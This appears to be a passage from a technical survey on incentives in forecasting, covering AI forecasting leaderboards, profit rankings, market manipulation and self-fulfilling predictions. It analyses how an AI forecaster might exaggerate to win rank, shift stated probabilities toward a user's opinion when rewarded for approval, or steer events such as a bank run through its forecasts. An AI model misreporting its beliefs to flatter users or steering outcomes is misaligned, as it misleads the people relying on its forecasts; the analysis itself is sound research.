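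Metaculus uses the sum instead of the average because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. Two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 21st and 41st because they had answered fewer questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster ranked by its average Brier score should skip questions that are hard to predict, even if it knows their exact probabilities. If it is ranked by its total relative score instead, it should answer every question, and it can gain by copying the crowd on questions it knows nothing about.

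Scores near the top of the Metaculus ranking were close. The winner averaged 18.9 points per question (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). Monroe and colleagues would expect strong entrants to gain by exaggerating in this kind of contest.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks entrants but offers no prize. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and half from databases. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench's main measure as a Brier score adjusted for difficulty and converted to a scale on which 100% is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50%. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster that cannot move that price still maximizes its expected adjusted score by reporting honestly.

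Entrants can also see an earlier market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the leaderboard from August 2026, that copying this price would earn about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better. ForecastBench's baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher. A high absolute score on these questions may therefore reflect information in the prompt more than forecasting skill.

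### Tuning, selection and models that aim at rank

A developer can tune a system to rank highly even if the underlying model is honest. For example, the developer might push the model's probabilities towards 0% and 100% before submitting them, or choose whichever version seems most likely to come first, as Landgraf did with his basketball model.

Multiple entries make the problem worse. Suppose a rival reports 60% and a developer enters two bots, one at 59% and the other at 61%. One of the bots beats the rival whatever happens. Kaggle's contest allowed two entries per participant. The event lottery does not solve this either, since the developer would have two of the three entries and about a two-thirds chance of winning. The principal would also need to limit how many entries each developer controls.

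Choosing the best of many models can favour exaggeration even if nobody intends it. Suppose the evidence supports 70% on every question, and one model reports 70% while another reports 90%. With 12 independent questions, the overconfident model has a 25% chance of getting the better Brier score. With 100 questions, its chance is about 1%. If a developer tests many overconfident models on different short sets of questions and keeps the highest scorer, it may well keep one that was merely lucky. (GRPO also compares answers with one another, but by the size of their rewards and not only by their rank.)

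Dominus's analysis shows how selection affects claims about the best AI forecaster. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Two entries beat the price in uncorrected tests: an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Dominus gives these results more weight than results found by searching for the best entry, because others had singled out both entries before the analysis.

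A model that itself aims for a high rank would need to know or guess that it was in a contest, and it would do better if it could predict its rivals' reports. The standard prompt that Metaculus used for its own bots on yes-or-no questions describes a job interview for a professional forecaster and contains background, news and an instruction to give a probability. It does not mention a leaderboard or other entrants, so a model would have to infer the contest from other information before it could exaggerate to win.

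Landgraf's account is direct evidence of strategic forecasting, but by a person tuning a statistical model. The leaderboard results give no comparable evidence of intent for AI entrants. Many top ForecastBench entries stay close to the market price, and one was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions. This could be hedging, but a forecaster that trusted the market would do the same. Dominus also warns that a forecast may resemble the price without copying it.

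Overconfidence could also come from poor judgement, a developer's adjustments or a strategy for winning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare a model's original answers with the submitted forecasts, and then give the model the same questions under two rewards, one for its score and one for coming first. If only the reward for rank made its answers more extreme, and the effect depended on the information it was given about its rivals, that would be good evidence that the model was optimising for rank.

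### Ranking by trading profit

Some evaluations turn AI forecasts into bets and measure profit. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price to its forecast earns the difference between its score and the market's. The largest prediction markets instead use order books, where traders choose how much to bet and trade at prices others offer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that profit in these markets no longer depends on accuracy in such a simple way.

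Suppose the market price is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, but it can make money by paying 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents on average. To profit on average, it only needs its forecast to be on the same side of the market price as the true probability.

The reverse can happen when an event has three possible outcomes. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The market's probabilities are 10%, 89% and 1%, and the forecaster's are 61%, 39% and 0%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market. But if it bets only on the first outcome, where its probability most exceeds the market's, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average.

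Gu and colleagues propose a way of betting that turns better accuracy into profit if trading costs are low enough. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and market price q, the forecaster buys G′(p) − G′(q) contracts, where G is the convex function behind a proper scoring rule. A negative number means betting against the event. The expected profit is

score advantage over the market + divergence − cost of moving the price,

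where the divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. Under the Brier score, it is (p − q)². In the example with a 90% forecast, the forecaster buys 0.8 contracts and expects to earn 0.08. Its score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the divergence adds 0.16. Under a market scoring rule, the cost of moving the price would cancel the divergence and leave a loss of 0.08.

Gu and colleagues tested this method on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using past prices from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. They assumed that the simulated bets would not move prices. The table gives some results for the version based on the Brier score, as percentages of the money spent.

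| Model | Score advantage | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

GPT-5.5 made a profit despite being less accurate than the market, because it disagreed with the market strongly enough. The models did not all forecast the same events, so the table is not a strict ranking. Gu and colleagues also cite results from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on real prediction markets, where every AI trading agent lost money even though several scored better than the market.

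Profits can also depend heavily on a few trades. In a live test, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It returned 80%, but only 24% without its three best and three worst trades.

A profit ranking therefore combines forecasting skill with the choice of bets, trading costs and luck. It also does not show the probabilities that the principal may want, since a trader who buys at 50 cents might believe 55% or 95%. A prize for the highest profit encourages reckless bets for the same reason that a prize for the highest score encourages exaggeration. For markets that use play money, Witkowski and colleagues mention the remedy of drawing the winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to its final balance. If no money leaves the market, each trader then maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected balance.

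## Rewards that depend on the report as well as on its accuracy

A forecaster with no rivals or partners may still misreport if it benefits from giving a particular forecast. A consultant may win more work by sounding confident, and a company that makes flu vaccines will sell more if health officials expect a bad season. Such gains violate the assumption that the score is the forecaster's only reward for its report, and they can distort a forecast even when the forecaster can't influence the event.

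### How far a bonus moves the report

Suppose the principal uses the Brier score, and the forecaster also receives a bonus of b times the probability it reports. If it believes q and reports p, it loses (p − q)² in expected score and gains b(p − q) in bonus. The net gain is

b(p − q) − (p − q)²,

which is largest at p = q + b/2. With b = 0.2, a forecaster that believes 60% reports 70%. It gives up 0.01 in expected score for 0.02 in bonus.

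If the principal multiplies the Brier score by k, the shift falls to b/(2k), but it never reaches zero, however small the bonus.

The shift is the same for every belief until the report reaches 100%. A principal who knows b can therefore subtract b/2 from each report, or restore honesty by deducting the bonus from the payment. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, point out that this kind of compensation works only if she knows the forecaster's stake and can offset it.

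Under the logarithmic score, the best report p for a forecaster with belief q satisfies p − q = b × p(1 − p), so the gap between report and belief shrinks near 0% and 100%. With b = 0.2, a forecaster that believes 95% reports 100% under the Brier score but only 95.8% under the logarithmic score.

A bonus that depends on a threshold distorts reports in a different way. Suppose the forecaster receives a bonus only if it reports at least 80%. If its belief is 60%, it has to overstate by 0.2 to get the bonus, which lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.04. It therefore gains by overstating when the bonus exceeds 0.04. In general, a bonus of B gives the forecaster a reason to overstate any belief less than √B below the threshold.

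With a bonus of 0.04, all forecasters with beliefs between 60% and 80% report exactly 80%, so the principal can't recover their beliefs by subtraction. If she wants to approve only when a forecaster's belief is at least 80%, she could require a report of 100%. Only forecasters with beliefs above 80% would then gain by overstating, but they would all report 100%, so she would learn only that their beliefs are above 80%.

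A bonus that depends only on the outcome gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. If it earns an extra amount a whenever the event happens, its expected bonus is a × q whatever it reports, so its best report is still q. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, makes the same point about a vaccine maker that earns more when flu is widespread. If the company is risk-neutral, this stake doesn't affect how it trades in a prediction market, but a risk-averse company might bet against widespread flu to insure itself against a mild season.

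### Adding approval to an AI system's reward

The same algebra applies if developers reward an AI forecaster for user approval or persuasiveness as well as calibration. Suppose the reward is the Brier score plus an approval rating, and the rating rises linearly by 0.1 as the stated probability goes from 0% to 100%. The forecaster then maximizes its expected reward by reporting a probability 5 percentage points higher than it believes. Approval for clear writing does not have this effect if it doesn't depend on the stated probability.

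Users may also prefer forecasts that match their own opinion. If u is the user's opinion and the approval rating falls by c(p − u)², the best report is

(q + c × u) / (1 + c).

With c = 0.5, a forecaster that believes the probability is 60% would report 70% to a user who believes it is 90%, and would give a different answer to a user with a different opinion. A user who wants to check her own view would get part of it back as if it were independent evidence.

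Approval can be harmless if users give it after the outcome is known. Suppose they approve whenever the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens. This rating is itself a proper scoring rule, so honesty remains strictly best when developers add it to the Brier score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives a general statement of the conflict between calibration and rewards that depend on the report apart from its accuracy.

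### Experts with a stake in the decision

A forecaster may also care about a decision that depends on its report. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks experts about hurricane risk before investing in flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, while one whose property would lose value may understate it.

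Suppose the city invests $100 million times the average report of ten experts. It pays each expert $100,000 × (1 − squared error), for a total budget of $1 million. One expert also earns $1 for every $1,000 the city invests. If she reports 5 percentage points above her true belief, the investment rises by $500,000 and she earns an extra $500, while her expected payment for accuracy falls by $250. This increase maximizes her expected total payment.

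In this example, the change in investment is proportional to

stake × (sensitivity of the investment)² / (budget × number of experts).

Sensitivity here is how much the investment would rise if the average report went from 0% to 100%, which is $100 million. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no mechanism can guarantee a smaller effect than this. If the decision depends on the reports at all, no finite budget removes manipulation completely. For decisions that respond more steeply to some beliefs than to others, they propose payments that make the incentive for accuracy strongest where the decision is most sensitive.

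Doubling the number of experts halves the effect without raising the budget. But each expert then earns half as much for being accurate, and so has less reason to research the question.

Bribery is easier to counter than an expert's own interests. Suppose the expert's $1 per $1,000 invested is a bribe from a builder, and the city would otherwise invest $50 million. The builder must pay about $50,000 to raise the investment by $500,000, so the bribe is worthwhile only if the builder earns more than about 10 cents on each extra dollar. Doubling the city's budget for experts would double this minimum return. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget can therefore eliminate bribes, provided the city always invests something. Their model assumes that the bribe is proportional to the whole investment. A builder who could pay only for the increase would find bribery profitable at any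 budget.

### Traders with interests outside the market

In a prediction market, other traders can correct a distorted price, but they may also mistake it for information. In *Composition of markets with conflicting incentives*, Dimitrov and Sami (2010) studied two markets on related events. Alice trades in the first market, then Bob and Alice trade in the second, in that order, so Alice can bluff in the first market and profit in the second.

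Chen and colleagues instead consider a trader, Alice, who receives an outside payoff that rises with the closing price. Alice trades once under LMSR, then Bob, who knows about this payoff, trades once, and the market closes.

In one of their examples, rescaled here to dollars, the LMSR scaling number is $100 and Alice receives $1 for each percentage point of the closing price. She believes the event has a 64% chance if her signal is high and a 54% chance if it is low. Bob also has a high or low signal. Whichever he has, the justified closing price is 10 points higher if Alice's signal is high than if it is low.

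If Bob assumes that Alice trades honestly, she can pretend to have a high signal by moving the price to 64%. When her signal is actually low, this lowers her expected trading profit by $2.10 but raises her outside payoff by $10, so honest trading is not an equilibrium. The principal could make honest trading an equilibrium by raising the scaling number to about $476, so that the lie costs Alice $10. But this would raise the principal's maximum loss from $69 to $330.

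Bob can still learn Alice's signal without this extra subsidy. If Alice has a high signal, she can move the price to 74.7%. The trade costs her only $2.80, which is worth paying to avoid being mistaken for someone with a low signal. If her signal were low, the same trade would cost her the full $10, so she would have no reason to make it. Bob can therefore infer her signal and set the correct closing price. Economists call this a *separating* equilibrium. It resembles Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get an education to prove their ability because it costs them less than it costs less able workers.

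A separating equilibrium exists if Alice is willing to push her report further with a high signal than with a low one. This always holds when her signal is unconditionally independent of Bob's, because being believed is then worth the same to her whichever signal she has. In markets with repeated trading, unconditionally independent signals encourage traders to delay.

The condition can fail when the signals are related. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the event is certain if both signals are high and unlikely otherwise, and the two signals almost always differ. If Alice's signal is low, she expects Bob's to be high, so she has a lot to gain by pretending that hers is high too. If hers really is high, Bob's is probably low, and convincing him hardly changes the price. In one version, she would move the price to at most 12% if her signal were high, but to as much as 66% if her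 signal were low and the move made Bob believe it was high. As a result, no trade can prove that her signal is high.

Information may also be lost when a separating equilibrium exists. The first example has another equilibrium, in which Alice always moves the price to 64%. Bob learns nothing from her trade and closes the market at 99% or 9%, depending on his own signal. When Alice's signal is low, the correct prices are 90% and 0%.

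Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect separation. One is that it maximises the traders' combined payoff when the outside payoff is linear or convex. In this example, however, Alice would prefer the uninformative equilibrium. Her average outside payoff is the same in both equilibria because Bob's closing price is right on average in each. But exaggerating to prove a high signal costs her $2.52 on average, while always trading to 64% costs her $0.21.

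The problem is worse when the stake is secret. Suppose Bob knows only that Alice might have an outside interest. Without one, she would honestly move the price to 64% after a high signal. If she has one and her signal is low, she can make the same trade, and Bob cannot tell the two cases apart. Chen and colleagues prove that full separation is then impossible whenever the outside payoff is large enough to make this imitation worthwhile. A principal therefore has reason to make traders disclose their interests.

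The order of trading also matters. If Alice traded after Bob, nobody could correct her, and she would face the same choice as a single forecaster with a bonus. With the payoffs in the example, her best closing price would be the square root of the correct probability, so she would close the market at 32% if the signals justified 10%.

Some manipulators don't care about trading losses. Huang and Shoham give the example of an assistant professor who wants a market to predict many citations for her paper before her tenure decision. If the manipulator trades first and the next trader knows she is a manipulator, he ignores her trade. If he doesn't suspect her, she imitates an honest trader with the highest possible signal. If he is unsure, she chooses at random which of the highest signals to imitate, since always choosing the top one might give her away.

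As a remedy, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far each trade can move the price. Honest traders usually need fewer trades to move the price to match their beliefs than a manipulator needs to push it towards an extreme. In simulations, the honest traders had usually revealed their information before the manipulator finished, and stopping the market at that point could give a much better forecast.

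### Do manipulated prices correct themselves?

Early experiments suggested that markets correct for attempts to manipulate prices. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market, run by Hanson and others, in which half the traders received extra money for higher prices. These traders tried to raise prices, but the others knew that manipulators were present and accepted trades at lower prices, so accuracy did not suffer. In an earlier field experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

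Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a platform that mainly uses its own currency. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and did nothing in the third. The 10-point gap between the first two groups fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

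Prices recovered faster in busier markets and in markets whose question was also on Metaculus. The table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week.

| How markets were divided | Higher half, or on Metaculus | Lower half, or not on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |

The evidence for these differences is weaker than for the overall effect, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But the pattern fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation of why prices recover only partly. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they don't bet enough to reverse the whole change. Some also treat the new price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it, though they have less reason to do so when they have an outside forecast.

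These manipulations were small, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which the bet would have cost more than about $2. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly during the week they studied. A larger price change might look less plausible and attract a stronger response, but a manipulator could also keep buying, which Rasooly and Rozzi did not do.

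How much such a distortion matters depends on how the principal uses the price. After 60 days, the average price in each group was still about 2.8 points from where it would have been if undisturbed. If the undisturbed price was an accurate probability, this difference adds only 0.0008 to the expected squared error, but it could change a decision that depends on whether the price is above a threshold.

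Large traders raise a different concern. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one rich trader, or "whale", with a fixed and mistaken belief. In a simplified version of the model, the price settles where the whale's orders balance everyone else's, and its error is

whale's share of all the money × error in the whale's belief.

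A whale with 40% of the money and a belief 10 points too high therefore raises the price by 4 points. In the simulations, a whale seemed to need about this share to cause meaningful error. Distortions lasted longer when the other traders were slow to learn or put a lot of weight on the market price.

This looks more reassuring than the field experiment, but the simulated traders received fresh, independent evidence about the election in every period. Traders in a small real market may have little to go on except the price. The whale was also trying to make money on its mistaken belief. A manipulator willing to lose money could push the price further with the same budget.

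### Manipulators as a subsidy to informed traders

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulation can make prices more accurate. A manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth loses money to better-informed traders. This potential profit encourages traders to gather information, and their trades may improve the price by more than the manipulator distorts it. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* therefore predicts that real-money markets open to almost anyone will become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate them.

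In Hanson and Oprea's model, the other traders are uncertain which price the manipulator wants. Greater uncertainty about this target can increase accuracy because it raises the returns to informed trading. The average target has no effect because traders allow for it in advance. Huang and Shoham point out that this requires traders to know the target's average and how much the target varies. They add that the result concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't rule out large errors in particular markets. They also note that it doesn't apply to market scoring rules.

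The argument also depends on traders being able to respond. If the principal runs a market with a fixed group of AI traders who cannot gather more evidence, a manipulator's losses may enrich those traders without making the price better informed. Even in an open market, the profit from correcting a price has to cover the cost of research, and small distortions offer little profit. Under LMSR with a scaling number of $100, someone who moves the price from a correct 50% to 55% has an expected loss of $0.50, and a trader who corrects it can expect to gain the same amount. If the price is moved to 70% instead, the expected profit from correcting it is $8.72.

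The principal also needs to trust the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers underused the information in market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market. Publicity about manipulators may therefore attract informed traders while making decision-makers less willing to rely on the price.

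AI forecasters could make prices easier to check and so make smaller corrections worthwhile. Automation alone does not guarantee this, since bots already did much of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment and the effects still lasted for two months. To correct a plausible but false price, a bot needs a probability estimate that does not depend on that price.

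## Forecasts that change the event they predict

In all the examples so far, the event was equally likely whatever the forecaster reported. This changes when people act on the forecast. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described.

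### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Let p be the published probability and f(p) the event's probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, in which case p is a *fixed point* of f.

If the event's probability f(p) varies continuously with the forecast p, without jumps, then there is at least one fixed point, where f(p) = p. Because f(p) lies between 0 and 1, it is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. Since f has no jumps, f(p) must equal p at one of those endpoints or somewhere between them.

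If f does jump, there may be no accurate forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast up to 50% makes the outbreak certain, and any higher forecast rules it out. The forecaster gets its best Brier score by reporting 50%, even though it knows that an outbreak will follow.

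Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting what would happen with and without social distancing. They also mention Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, when new measures would have little effect.

A forecaster can also randomise. In the Covid example, it could toss a coin to decide whether to report 50% or 51%. Outbreaks would follow every report of 50% and no report of 51%, so each individual forecast would be badly wrong. But outbreaks would follow half of the forecasts overall, which is close to the average forecast of 50.5%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn randomised forecasts that are accurate in this average sense, even if f jumps.

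### Accuracy and predictability

Even if f is smooth and has a single fixed point, a proper scoring rule usually rewards a different report. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

Each extra percentage point in the forecast makes the event 0.4 points more likely, and the only accurate report is 60%. The expected Brier score has the same form as in the first section, with f(p) in place of a fixed belief:

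−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Report | True chance afterwards | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.004 | 0.246 | −0.250 |
| 60% (accurate) | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | −0.234 |
| 80% (best score) | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | −0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | −0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | −0.240 |

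The best-scoring report is 80%, which is 12 points above the true chance it produces. Even a report of 100% scores as well as the accurate one.

The report now affects both losses. A higher forecast makes the event more likely, which moves its probability further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Near the fixed point, this gain outweighs the loss from inaccuracy. Reporting 61% instead of 60% increases the loss from inaccuracy by less than 0.00004 and reduces the loss from unpredictability by about 0.0008.

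A forecaster that reports 60% scores −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it does not, so it benefits if the event becomes more likely. Its stake in the outcome is the difference between the two scores, which equals G′(p), the slope of the convex function that defines the scoring rule. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, this stake is zero only for a report of 50%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* (fitting the forecast to the world as it is) from *steering* (changing the world to fit the forecast). If the event's chance stayed at 60%, raising the report to 80% would lower the expected score by 0.04. But the higher forecast raises the chance to 68%, which adds 0.048, for a net gain of 0.008.

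The next table varies the strength of the forecaster's influence and keeps the fixed point at 60%. The slope is how many percentage points the event's chance rises for each percentage point added to the forecast.

| Slope of f | Best report (Brier) | True chance afterwards | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 5.3 |
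| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 |

Weak influence leads to small errors. Once the slope reaches one half, the forecaster scores best by claiming certainty. More influence then reduces the error, because the forecast comes closer to fulfilling itself. A very influential forecaster can therefore look accurate while largely determining the outcome.

If forecasts tend to defeat themselves, the forecaster shades them towards 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning without a forecast. A forecast of 90% lowers that chance to 64%, and the only accurate forecast is about 78%. But under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score is about 70%, because it keeps more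 supporters voting, which raises the favourite's chance to 83% and makes the result easier to predict.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct an f for which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero.

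This is because an accurate report of this kind can earn the best expected score only if the forecaster has no influence on the outcome at that point or no stake in it. Otherwise, as in the central example, shifting the report slightly in the right direction makes the outcome more predictable, and this raises the expected score by more than the lost accuracy lowers it. A randomly drawn f almost never has a fixed point that meets either condition.

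For a yes-or-no event, the best report p satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

unless it is 0% or 100%. The error is thus the forecaster's influence, f′, times its stake, G′, divided by G″, the curvature of G. The curvature determines how heavily the rule punishes small misreports. Under the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(p) × (p − 0.5), which in the central example is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

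The principal can use this formula to bound the error without knowing f exactly. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the Brier score and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. In the central example, a forecaster rewarded by the logarithmic score reports about 73%, and the true chance is then 65%. This cuts the error from 12 points to 8.

If L is below 1, f has only one fixed point. The distance from the best report to that fixed point is at most the bound on the error divided by 1 − L. This distance can be large even when the error is small. Suppose that f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and f(p) = 80% for higher forecasts. The only fixed point is 80%, where the expected Brier score is −0.16. Reporting 0% instead lowers the event's chance from 80% to 2.4%, so the forecast is nearly accurate and its expected score rises to −0.024.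 Oesterheld and colleagues use a function of this type to prove that, as L approaches 1, no strictly proper rule can guarantee that the best report stays near the fixed point.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The formula suggests choosing a rule with a high curvature relative to the stake it creates. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule, which in terms of a single probability has

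G(p) = e^(Kp) / K.

The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 40, the forecaster in the central example reports 61.7%, and the true chance is 60.7%. The principal can bring the report as close to the true chance as they like by increasing K.

The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a misreport of a given size is proportional to e^(Kp), where p is the true probability. With K = 40, the penalty is about 485 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

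They also prove that a different formula would not avoid this. Any rule that guarantees a small error for every f with slopes up to L must penalize misreports far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The ratio between these penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the principal considers only probabilities between 25% and 75%. These results cover the worst case, so a principal who knows more about f might need less protection.

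With three or more outcomes, the error cannot be made arbitrarily small. A football match, for example, can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines on this surface join forecasts that have the same expected score if they are accurate, so the forecaster loses little by shifting its report a short way along one.

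Oesterheld and colleagues construct an f in which this sideways shift moves the true probabilities uphill, towards a higher expected score. Making the surface steeper doesn't help, because it also increases the gain from moving uphill. The principal could penalize sideways shifts more by using a contour that bends sharply, but a contour around a large part of the triangle must bend gently somewhere.

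For small L, the worst-case error under any proper rule is therefore at least proportional to L. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem does not rule out a proper rule with small errors in practice. It does rule out a single proper rule that works for every number of outcomes and every required level of accuracy.

### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how large the errors would be for a forecaster that always finds the report with the best expected score. They did not test a trained AI system. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line functions like the one in the central example, with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points from 0% to 100%.

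For slopes up to one half, the largest errors matched the theoretical bounds under both the Brier and the logarithmic scores. With a slope of one half and a fixed point just above 50%, a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score reports 100% when the true chance is about 75%. For steeper slopes, the largest errors were smaller.

In a second set of simulations, the event had five possible outcomes and the forecaster received the Brier score. For each outcome, the researchers drew a random probability distribution over what would happen if the forecaster were certain of that outcome. For a less certain forecast, the true probabilities were a weighted average of these five distributions. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of five distributions and stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, which left 948.

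Errors here are straight-line distances between two lists of probabilities. For example, overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives an error of about 0.10.

| Distance from the best report to | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities afterwards | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
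| The fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31). They correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even 20% for each outcome (0.41), which fits the idea that a more lopsided forecast gives the forecaster a larger stake in the outcome.

With five outcomes, the bound based only on the forecaster's influence was very loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A bound that also used the submitted forecast exceeded the error by only 0.06. The principal can calculate this tighter bound once she has the forecast, if she knows how strongly people might respond to it.

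These averages depend on how the researchers drew the functions. Random distributions give the forecaster considerable influence, whereas a forecast that few people read might have almost none. The simulations show that substantial errors do not require an unusual f, but a principal cannot use them to determine how large the error in a particular forecast will be.

### Choosing between accurate forecasts

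The problem does not disappear if the forecaster must be accurate, because there may be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true.

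If the system considers only these three forecasts, its expected Brier score is −0.24 at 60% and −0.09 at either 10% or 90%. It avoids 60% because the outcome would be harder to predict. The rule gives it no reason to prefer that the bank is probably safe rather than probably facing a run, although the difference matters greatly to the depositors.

If the system can report any probability, it scores best by predicting a run with certainty. The true chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected score is −0.054. Among low reports, the best is about 3%, which makes the chance of a run 8% and the expected score −0.078. In this example, the best report under the logarithmic score is also high, at about 97%.

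More generally, the expected score of an accurate forecast is G(p), and G is strictly convex. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best fixed point for a yes-or-no event is therefore always the lowest or the highest one. Which of the two is better depends on the rule. Under the exponential rule described above, G increases with p, so the rule favours the highest fixed point and hence the bank run. Its mirror image would favour the lowest. A principal who wanted a particular outcome could choose the rule accordingly, but she would then be using it to steer events.

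Accuracy alone is also a weak test of such a forecaster. Suppose the probability of an event always becomes whatever the forecaster publishes. Reporting 50% every time is then perfectly accurate, but it gives the worst expected Brier score of any constant forecast and does not help anyone distinguish one case from another. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every accuracy test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

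This matters for proposals to make AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system trained to have no goals of its own, notes that even a system trying to predict correctly can affect events through its predictions. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the danger lies in the choice between self-fulfilling answers. Influence itself is not the danger in this view, because people consult forecasters in order to act on what they learn.

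One way to remove the choice is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the answer no longer describes the actual situation once somebody has read it. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 30% without a forecast. Publishing 30% would lower the chance to 24.6%, so the forecast would be wrong.

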